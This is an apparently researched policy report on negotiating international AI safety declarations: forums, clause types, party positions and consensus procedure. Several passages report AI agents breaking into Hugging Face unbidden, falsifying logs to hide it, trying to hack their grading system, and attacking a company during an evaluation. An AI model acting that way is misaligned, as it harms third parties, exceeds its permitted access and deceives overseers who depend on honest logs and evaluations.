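# How states and developers reach, or fail to reach, joint declarations on AI safety

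## Joint declarations on AI safety and who takes part

France hosted an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and 58 countries signed its joint statement. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, as Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) reported. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi a year later, and its Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists both countries among the declaration's endorsers, along with China and Russia. The same US administration was in office for both summits. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration that the United States endorsed came out the next day, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

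Governments have issued joint declarations on AI safety since 2023, when the UK held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. AI developers and civil society groups try to influence the wording. The parties disagree on the basic question of whether to control how people use AI or to limit how capable it becomes.

### What a declaration is

A declaration is a joint political statement that creates no legal duty. The same is true of the statements, principles, communiqués and outlooks that governments also issue, but governments still care which title they use. Leaders of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, ended their November 2026 meeting with a "Shenzhen Outlook". ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) noted that most recent meetings had produced a "joint declaration", that members settled for a reduced formula in 2025 because they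 disagreed, and that in 2018 they issued no common text at all.

A treaty binds the states that consent to it, usually by signing it and then ratifying it through their own constitutional procedures. After that, breaking its terms violates international law. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, for example, has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Joining the protocol on blinding lasers obliges a state to give up those weapons. The New Delhi declaration is not binding, so states that endorse it do not have to change what they do with AI.

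UN General Assembly resolutions can't generally bind states, but they can set up institutions within the UN. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025) lists a resolution that created an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. The signatories in Paris could only reaffirm their commitment to starting such a dialogue. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

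A company commitment is a developer's promise about its own conduct, even if governments write the text. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, drew up a voluntary code of conduct for model developers in 2023 as part of the Hiroshima process. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes how companies that choose to take part report on their practices through a framework run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

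### Why states bargain over words that bind no one

The European Union spent months on the procedure for endorsing the Paris statement, even though it classed the statement as a "non-binding instrument". According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European Commission told the Council in November 2024 that it meant to endorse the summit's texts, and on 2 December the Council authorised it to negotiate. National officials discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, and their comments changed the final version. The Council then held a vote by written procedure, which it extended twice. The vote closed on the evening of 6 February with every delegation in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025).

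The parties to the weapons convention met in November 2026 to decide what to do about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving the strike. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported that negotiators argued for hours overnight about a few words and finished after four in the morning. They were settling a mandate, which sets out what a negotiating group may produce and by when, and it did not require anyone to give up a weapon.

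One reason for the effort is that drafters like to start from wording that states have already accepted, so a phrase that gets through once tends to come back. The Paris *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), as reproduced by Digital Watch, opens with a note that it concerns only civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". A government that wanted to include military AI would have had to reopen a question that earlier summits had settled.

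Voluntary commitments can also become binding. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, told reporters after the New Delhi summit that countries should build binding commitments on the voluntary ones. The weapons talks show how this might happen. Government experts there had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before anyone had settled whether it would be binding, Anews reported. Both supporters and opponents of a treaty see such a text as a first draft of one, which is why opponents contest it early.

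Governments and their critics also use joint declarations in domestic debates. In September 2026, ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the American-drafted Carolina Principles. Among other things, these call on governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) had proposed such a body for the UK, a G20 member, to oversee the most advanced AI development. British opponents of the proposal can now quote a text that their own government endorsed, although the principles do not forbid a new regulator.

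Reputation also matters, especially to hosts. Ritchie and colleagues credit the UK with the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the US and China signed, but concede that the UK's international leverage is limited. India's government said it delayed the New Delhi declaration by a day to collect as many signatures as possible.

The EU's procedure and the long night in Geneva are good evidence that governments think wording matters, but none of this proves that declarations change what anyone does. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, dismissed the New Delhi text as "another round of generic voluntary promises". She took its broad support, especially the American signature, as a sign that it required nothing of the industry. She has a point, but broad support alone doesn't show that a text is undemanding, since 128 states belong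 to the weapons convention and its rules are binding. Russell called the New Delhi commitments "not completely inconsequential".

### Controlling deployment and restraining capability

Deployment controls are rules on how finished AI systems are tested, released, used and monitored. In a declaration they might read like this (drafters generally keep the word "shall" for treaties):

- We will ask developers to let an independent body test each frontier model before they release it. (A frontier model is one among the most capable that exist at the time.)
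- We will ask companies that operate AI systems to report serious incidents to a national authority within three days.

Capability restraint means limits on how capable the AI systems that are built may become, or on how fast developers build them. Pauses and bans fall under it. Sample clauses:

- We will not permit anyone to train a model with more than an agreed amount of computing power.
- We call on all developers to pause the training of models more capable than today's for six months.
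- We will prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at practically every intellectual task, until there is broad agreement that people can control it.

A developer could comply with every clause in the upper list and still build the most powerful system it knows how to. The clauses in the lower list would stop or slow that work, no matter how carefully the developer tested or how well it behaved.

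Some measures do not fall clearly on either side. One example is a rule that a developer must test a model at fixed points during training and may continue only if the model passes. Such a rule sets no ceiling on capability in advance. It amounts to a testing requirement if every model passes, and to a ban if the threshold is too strict for any model to meet. Two governments might therefore agree on the wording of the rule and then disagree about the threshold in its annex. The quality of the tests also matters. Brookings came away from New Delhi with the impression that testers are struggling, because new models reach the top scores on existing tests and have abilities that the tests do not measure.

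The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to take a certain step if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. These commitments are also hard to classify as a group. A promise to add safeguards before release is a deployment control, while a promise to stop training is capability restraint. A rule against using an unreleased model for a company's own AI research is another awkward case, because it restricts a use, but that use is making the next model better.

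This distinction overlaps with an older one in AI policy, between regulating use and regulating development, but the two are not the same. The British government wrote in 2022 that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", a line that Ritchie and colleagues trace through several years of British policy. A state can regulate development heavily, with security rules for laboratories and reports on large training runs, without limiting the systems that developers produce.

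Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration limits AI capability. On safety, the New Delhi declaration does little more than recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", which is weak even as a control on deployment.

### Four ways to adopt a text

Under consensus, a text passes without a vote if no participant formally objects. Unanimity requires every participant to say yes, so silence or abstention is not enough. Under majority vote, a text passes if more than half of those voting, or some larger fixed share, support it. Under open signature, the host publishes a text and each state chooses whether to endorse it.

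People often confuse consensus with unanimity. Business Standard reported that the G20 ministers "unanimously agreed" to the Carolina Principles, while the host's announcement was headlined *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026). The difference matters because, under consensus, a government that dislikes a text but does not want to be blamed for blocking it can stay silent.

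Talks on autonomous weapons show how much the decision rule can affect the outcome. In the autumn of 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) carried a statement from the International Committee of the Red Cross citing that number. No single state could stop that vote, but any state can block a proposal in the weapons convention, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Supporters of binding rules did not get a mandate to negotiate them there.

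When a declaration is open for signature, a state that objects to the text can decline to sign, as the United States did in Paris, but it cannot stop others from signing. The New Delhi declaration was open in this way. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated nine days before the summit's main session, leaves the number of countries blank and lists the endorsers as A, B and C. By 21 February, 88 countries and organisations had signed. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

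### The forums and their powers

| Forum | Who decides | How it adopts texts | Can they bind anyone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI summits | States and organisations at the host's invitation | Open signature in Paris and New Delhi | No |
| UN General Assembly | 193 member states | Majority vote, or consensus if nobody asks for a vote | Resolutions do not bind states; a treaty text it adopts binds those that ratify |
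| Weapons convention, Geneva | 128 states | Consensus | Yes, by a new protocol, for states that accept it |
| G7 | Seven countries, with the EU taking part | Consensus | No |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | No |
| APEC | 21 economies | Consensus | No |

The AI summits have no charter and no permanent membership, so much depends on the host. They have been held at Bletchley in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, and then in Paris and New Delhi. Switzerland will hold the next one in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Brookings describes the Bletchley meeting as a closed event about risk and the New Delhi one as closer to a trade show, with 300,000 attendees and the spread of AI as its main theme.

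The weapons convention is the only body in the table whose parties meet to write binding rules, and it covers conventional weapons. In November 2026 the parties gave their expert group two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The group's remit does not include civilian frontier models, so a rule about them would need a separate treaty process, which the General Assembly could start.

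The three economic groupings matter mainly because of their members. The US, China and Russia all belong to the G20 and APEC. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said every G20 country backed the Carolina Principles, which were due to go to the group's leaders in December 2026. APEC has done less, though accounts differ. City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) describes the Shenzhen text as a four-year roadmap that covers AI governance. ABC Color found only praise for APEC's efforts to advance discussion, and its account is safer to rely on because it quotes the text.

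Attending these meetings does not give participants a say in the text. People from more than 100 countries came to the Paris summit, including company executives, researchers and campaigners. The copy of the summit's text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. Elon Musk, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI appeared at the G20 ministers' meeting in North Carolina, but none of them had a vote. To influence the text, developers and campaigners have to work through governments that have a vote.

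## What governments, developers and campaigners want from a declaration

Negotiators rarely publish what they would settle for, so outsiders have to infer their positions from speeches, press conferences and essays. A government that expects to bargain has reason to sound less flexible than it is, but public statements still show fairly clearly what each party asks for and which clauses it would refuse.

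### The United States

JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Kratsios made a similar case when he rejected global governance in New Delhi, as did Donald Trump in his address to APEC leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," Trump said, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). The administration uses SI, short for superintelligence, to mean AI in general. Campaigners who want to ban superintelligence mean something much narrower, so the word could cause confusion in a shared draft.

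Treasury secretary Scott Bessent defends this position on security grounds. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American labs to "continue at the frontier". On this view, a limit that American labs obeyed and others evaded would leave the country less safe, however well the American models behaved. Bessent's claim about Chinese models is overstated, though, because agents built with OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

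The administration is more open to deployment controls when it can agree them directly with China. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the Shenzhen meeting he also announced an understanding on weapons, saying in one sentence that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second version would allow an autonomous system to carry out a minor strike. According to VOA, neither government put the understanding into a written statement after the talks, so nobody has had to choose between them.

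Trump also said after the summit that he and Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. This is consistent with his speech if he objects to rules from international bodies but not to rules he negotiates with Xi himself. That distinction would also explain why his government could reject global governance and then endorse the New Delhi declaration, which is not binding. The administration does refuse anything that would slow American labs or help Chinese ones. Three days before the speech, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

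### China

Chinese officials ask for equal access to the technology and a central role for the United Nations. The foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said in June 2026 that AI "should not be owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest and rivalry" (Global Times, *AI should not be owned by major countries*, 2026). She also called for a "non-discriminatory environment for AI development". If a declaration included that phrase, China could cite it against American chip controls.

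Her colleague Guo Jiakun said in September that the UN should have a central role in a "fairer and more equitable" system of AI governance, and that China was ready to keep talking to the United States (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi urged the two countries to address AI security risks and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

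Calls from American executives to slow AI development got a hostile reception. Guo replied on 14 September that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). An editorial in the state-backed newspaper Global Times went further, describing the proposal as an attempt to curb China's development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

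Guo did not quite reject capability restraint. Mint reports that the question he was answering combined the slowdown with a claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would be dangerous, and his published answer does not mention speed. China may be refusing a slowdown that Americans design, and Guo did not say what it would think of a limit that applied equally to everyone. It would probably dislike that too, because its government treats AI as a source of growth and national power, and senior figures in its AI industry have generally not argued for slowing down.

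### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU has binding rules and wants declarations that fit them. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them for serious risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, but the developer doesn't have to stop when it crosses that threshold. EU negotiators can therefore easily accept clauses on testing and notification, but they would struggle to accept a text that described such duties as a mistake. The Carolina Principles warn only against *new* regulatory bodies, which may have made them easier for the G20's European members to accept.

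Britain declined to sign the Paris statement for almost the opposite reason to the one Vance's speech suggests for the Americans. A government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Within days the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. British ministers want declarations to say more about misuse and security. They prefer to regulate how AI is used, so they would probably not welcome a limit on capability.

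The UK also signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026 with the United States, India and seven other countries. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* describes it as a framework for protecting sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains. The declaration shows that Britain and America can agree on this kind of security text.

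### India and other developing countries

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and co-chair of the Paris summit, argued there that AI governance has to include access for everyone as well as risk management, because the countries of the Global South are the shortest of computing power, skilled people, data and money. These countries can suffer from AI systems they had no part in building, and they have little say in the rules. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven international AI governance initiatives it examined, while seven rich countries belonged to all of them.

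Developing countries ask for computing power, training and a say in decisions. In return, they can usually accept mild safety language. China has courted them on this point. More than 140 states co-sponsored its 2024 General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity, which passed by consensus. Developing countries would find a cap on AI capability much harder to accept, at least if it let today's leaders keep what they have while forbidding latecomers to catch up.

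India's interests are mixed. It speaks for countries that want wider access, but with the San Francisco Declaration it has also joined a smaller group that wants to guard sensitive technology.

### Developers

The most prominent call for restraint from inside the industry is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. He asks companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and he says that this does not mean halting training.

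His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they could inspect the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", which would be a form of capability restraint. Governments would support this coordination where the law makes it difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

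Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the lead of the US and its allies, and he backs restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants action against unauthorised distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. From China's perspective, he is proposing joint restraint together with a plan to keep China behind.

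In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei also rejects a pause, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems develop their own successors.

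Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk also endorsed the idea, but he said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could keep new capabilities out of public products, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk was describing a control on deployment, so his support for "pacing" would not extend to a clause on capability.

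Mark Zuckerberg of Meta turned down the coordinated slowdown. He argued that every lab already has reasons to move at a safe pace, because users will not want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security without asking rivals to do the same, as Mathur reported in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026). He welcomed independent evaluators and suggested that labs put most of their computing power into products for people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement". Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, similarly said that safety is an engineering problem rather than a legal one, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). That view weakens the case for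 new rules or a slowdown.

Amodei and Zuckerberg agree about evaluators but disagree about whether a developer's self-interest is enough to keep everyone else safe. Zuckerberg's argument works well for harms to a company's customers or harms that a court can make the company pay for. It is weak for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, because the company can't lose more than it has. Amodei fears such disasters and thinks commercial competition makes them more likely.

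Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, sounds less relaxed than Zuckerberg. He wrote in November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. He wanted researchers to leave the "default path", VOA reported.

### Campaigners

Some campaigners want governments to deal with the harms that AI already causes. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter distracted from the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, synthetic media and the concentration of power. They asked for transparency and accountability from the companies responsible. A declaration would satisfy these campaigners if it led to enforceable duties. They are wary of voluntary promises, as Kak's reaction to the New Delhi text shows.

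Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares their distrust of the industry. He accepts Amodei's claim that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting companies regulate themselves. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing the race down.

Other campaigners want to stop superintelligence before anyone builds it. A joint statement in October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely and the public strongly supports it. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, called on lawmakers in November 2026 to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, saying this could not wait until 2027.

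Supporters of a ban can accept testing rules, but not as a substitute for a ban. They argue that a test before release comes too late if the system can already do damage inside the laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face gives this argument some support because it happened during an evaluation.

### What divides them

The parties disagree about how dangerous AI is. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a badly behaved swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Trump told Huang in September that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Mint. Someone who shares Amodei's view will give up far more for restraint than someone who shares Trump's.

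Even when people agree about the danger, a slowdown helps only if they can do something useful with the time. Amodei thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling powerful ones.

Even a party worried about AI may refuse restraint if it thinks others will cheat. Amodei proposes putting evaluators inside companies, as some bank regulators do with their supervisors. That could work between companies in one country, but getting Chinese evaluators into American labs, or the reverse, would be far harder. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, uses game theory to explain that a coordinated effort fails if one party won't comply. This is truer of a voluntary pact among close rivals than of a law, which can bind an unwilling company.

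Notification is easier to agree on, but the problem still arises. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

Governments and developers are also less willing to accept restraint when they have more to lose by it. Zuckerberg wrote in August that any policy that delayed American models by even a month could seriously endanger the country's lead, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*. Trump says that the US leads "by a lot". These claims are hard to reconcile, since a large lead should survive a month's delay. Alberto argues instead, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that American labs have room to slow down because China is so far behind. But Chris McGuire of the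 Council on Foreign Relations thinks that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. If so, both countries have a reason to refuse a pause, since it might erase the US lead or keep China from catching up.

Finally, restraint might preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it starts. The Global Times accused Amodei of wanting to uphold an American monopoly, Karpf does not trust the front-runner to set the pace, and Zuckerberg says no small group of companies or governments should hold the power of advanced AI. All three worry about concentrated power, but no clause would satisfy them all, because the newspaper objects to excluding China, Karpf wants public regulation, and Zuckerberg wants each lab to decide for itself.

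Parties also share a worry about losing control but draw opposite conclusions from it. Bessent and Amodei both fear AI-driven cyberattacks, but Bessent concludes that American labs must stay at the frontier, while Amodei concludes that everyone at the frontier should move more slowly. A drafter therefore can't assume that two delegations will accept the same clause because both are "gravely concerned" about a risk.

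### How the 2026 incidents changed positions

Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and tried to hide the intrusion by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. Punto Informatico reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company during an outside evaluation in August.

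Amodei says the Hugging Face attack helped to change his mind. He was struck that the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". That timing is consistent with the attack having prompted the discussions, but doesn't establish that it did.

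Zuckerberg opposed delays to American models in August, and in September he still opposed a coordinated slowdown, despite Meta's own incident. He presented Meta's decision to delay Muse as evidence that companies will act without an agreement.

The incidents probably affected what the American and Chinese governments chose to discuss. The two governments agreed in September to set up the incident channel, and Triolo thinks an agent breaking into websites in either country is a likely reason to use it. Bessent also listed uncontrollable autonomous agents among the threats that future talks might cover. Neither government moved towards restraint. Trump still opposed global regulation in November, and Guo's September statements closely resemble what Mao said in June.

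It makes sense that the incidents affected notification and evaluation more than restraint. They were evidence about how AI systems can misbehave, but they gave governments no new reason to trust each other and did not reduce the disadvantages of falling behind.

### Where the parties stand on five clauses

The table compares the parties' positions on five clauses a drafter might propose. The capability threshold would require developers to stop training at an agreed level of capability until they could show their safeguards were adequate. The pause would stop all training of more capable models for a fixed period. "Probably" marks an inference from a party's other positions.

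| Party | Testing before release | Incident notification | Human control of weapons | Capability threshold | Pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US administration | Will exchange methods; probably no to an international duty | Yes, with China | Yes, at least for "major" actions | No | No |
| China | Probably, through the UN | Yes, with the US | Yes, by Bessent's account | Probably no | Probably no |
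| EU | Yes; its law already requires evaluation | Yes; its law already requires reporting | Mainly for member states to decide | As a trigger for extra duties | Probably no |
| UK | Probably | Probably | Probably, in principle | Probably no | Probably no |
| India and other developing countries | Probably, if voluntary | Probably | Divided over a treaty | Probably no, unless they gain access | Probably no |
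| Developers that favour pacing | Yes | Yes | Outside the pacing plan | Amodei probably yes, if rivals are bound too; Musk probably no | Amodei no; others unclear |
| Developers against coordinated pacing | Yes, if each lab decides for itself | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
| Campaigners on present harms | Probably, if the law requires it | Probably | Probably | Low priority | Low priority |
| Campaigners against superintelligence | Yes, but not enough | Yes, but not enough | Probably | Only as a step towards a ban | Yes |

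## How consensus rules work and how one objection blocks a text

Several parties would refuse a capability threshold or a pause. Under consensus, a single refusal can block the text, depending on the forum's rules and who refuses.

### From the agenda to the gavel

States that want to write a declaration on frontier models by consensus first have to agree on an agenda. A government that does not want to discuss limits on capability should object at this point, because a topic missing from the agenda rarely appears in the text. UN bodies have some protection against this. They usually settle matters of substance by consensus but vote on procedural disputes, since procedure can determine the outcome (UNCITRAL, 2007). UNCITRAL is the UN's commission on trade law, and its secretariat collected the UN legal office's opinions on consensus for a note on working methods.

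Next, the chair circulates a draft. This gives the chair an advantage, because other delegations have to ask for changes and defend them, while words that nobody mentions stay in. Delegations send in their amendments, and the chair puts the disputed words in square brackets. A clause on testing might then look like this:

> Participants [will] [are encouraged to] ask developers to let an independent body test each frontier model before its release [, in accordance with national law].

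The first two brackets show that the delegations have not decided whether the clause contains a commitment. The wording in the last bracket would let a country with no law on testing do nothing.

Most of the remaining work is removing brackets. The chair usually hands the hardest ones to a small group that includes the main opponents, since a dozen people in a side room can bargain over wording more easily than a hundred delegations can in public. Negotiators sometimes fail to agree. When UNCITRAL could not settle parts of a draft convention on time limits for claims in international sales, it left them in brackets for a later diplomatic conference to decide.

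When time is nearly up, the chair issues a clean draft, choosing the wording wherever the delegations could not agree. The draft may please nobody, but a government that objects at that point has to do so in front of everyone and take the blame for the wasted work.

Finally, the chair tells the full meeting that, as the chair understands it, the participants wish to adopt the text by consensus. If nobody objects, the chair brings down the gavel and the text is adopted. Some chairs move fast to stop a known opponent from getting the floor. *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?*, a legal analysis reposted by DIPublico, calls this an apparent abuse of office and adds that a chair who does it probably knows there is no consensus.

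### What counts as an objection

The UN legal office has repeatedly advised that consensus has no authoritative definition, although in UN practice the test is generally whether anyone formally objects. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea defines it as "the absence of any formal objection", while the rules of the World Population Conference defined it as "general agreement without vote, but not necessarily unanimity".

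A delegation can criticise a text without blocking its adoption. When UNCITRAL sent the General Assembly a draft convention on international bills of exchange, the French delegate did not oppose this, but he said the draft's shortcomings would discourage states from joining and asked for his full statement to be included in the report. The UN legal office treats such a statement as a reservation, which does not prevent adoption.

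States sometimes disagree about whether they have expressed a reservation or made a formal objection. UNCITRAL's report on its 1973 session recorded a decision on commercial arbitration as unanimous. African members, who had expressed a reservation about one paragraph, later said that there had been no consensus on that paragraph. According to the legal office, to block consensus they would have needed to object formally when the chair asked.

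A government that wants to distance itself further from a text can announce that it is not taking part in the decision. If it still lets the chair declare a consensus, it is treated as absent. The legal office counts every other silent delegation as having joined the consensus.

The effect of a formal objection depends on the forum. In most UN bodies, an objection has the same effect as requesting a vote, and a single member can force one. The objection prevents consensus, but the objector may then lose the vote by a hundred to one. An objection blocks the text only if the rules require consensus and don't allow a vote, and the legal office describes such bodies as rare.

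Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe, who presided over the UN conference that wrote the law of the sea convention, wanted the conference to work by consensus but thought the procedure belonged in a gentleman's agreement rather than in its rules, according to DIPublico. UNCITRAL has a similar arrangement. By 2007 it had held one formal vote in almost forty years, on whether to reopen a decision about moving its secretariat to Vienna.

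The G20, APEC and the weapons convention all lack this fallback.

### Bolivia's objection at Cancun

The UN climate talks had no fallback when consensus failed because their parties never agreed on rules of procedure after concluding the climate convention in 1992. Consensus applied by default, according to a news account quoted in Ecolomics International's *Cancun 2010 Analyses*.

At the Cancun conference in December 2010, Bolivia objected to both main texts at an informal plenary, in the two working groups and in the closing plenaries, as Third World Resurgence recounts. Its government would not endorse any document without binding emission cuts, The Hindu reported in *Mix of optimism, consensus and compromise at Cancun*. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister, who was chairing, told the Bolivian delegate, Pablo Solon, that she took note of his opinion and that the text was approved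 if there were no other objections, according to EVWind's *Final accord reached at Cancun despite Bolivia’s objection*. The conference adopted the agreements at about 3:45 a.m.

Solon argued that consensus requires the absence of any explicit objection. According to notes published by the Green Party of Canada, he proposed that the meeting "takes note" of the text, which would have recorded it without adopting it. Espinosa replied that consensus does not mean unanimity and that she could not let one country veto the will of 193 others. Third World Network reported that the American envoy, Todd Stern, suggested the practice in the climate talks had been "general agreement rather than consensus".

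Solon was right by the UN legal office's account. Espinosa's statement is true, but it only means that states can adopt a text by consensus while disagreeing about its substance. Bolivia had objected to the adoption itself. Stern makes a better defence by admitting that the chair was applying a different standard.

Others, including the economist Gernot Wagner, welcomed the ruling. In *The rule of consensus doesn't mean unanimity*, Wagner (2010) pointed out that unanimous consent among 190-odd countries is almost always out of reach. The agreements that Bolivia wanted to stop included a fund to help pay for climate action and a framework for adapting to climate change.

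The ruling held because nobody else joined the objection. Bolivia threatened to go to court, according to Climate Action's *Cancun agreement is ecocide says UN ambassador who then threatens court*, and Solon warned, "It may be Bolivia tonight, but it could be any country tomorrow." He was probably wrong that it could be any country, because there would be little point in a chair adopting an AI declaration over an American or Chinese objection. One of the two leading AI powers would have just publicly rejected the text.

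### Consensus minus one

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which later became the OSCE, wrote an exception to consensus into its rules instead of leaving the matter to a chair. Its ministers adopted the exception with immediate effect in Prague in January 1992, while Yugoslavia was breaking up, according to the OSCE's *2nd Meeting of the CSCE Council*. Paragraph 16 of the Prague Document allowed the CSCE to act without the consent of the state concerned in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments, but only through political declarations or other political steps outside that state's territory. The exception was meant to keep one state from blocking action by itself, according to CVCE (2005), an archive of European history.

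The participating states used the rule that year to suspend Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro. Yugoslavia did not return until November 2000. OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State* gives this as the only time the states have used the rule. Yugoslavia complained to the United Nations (UN) that the formula deprived it of its right to take part in decisions about its own crisis. It also told the UN that paragraph 16 had left it unable to accept a declaration or prevent its adoption.

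This exception removes only the offending state's veto, so a single ally can still protect it by objecting. That may be one reason states rarely use the exception. It also requires commitments clear enough for a state to violate grossly, and the New Delhi declaration contains none.

### A spatial model of the veto

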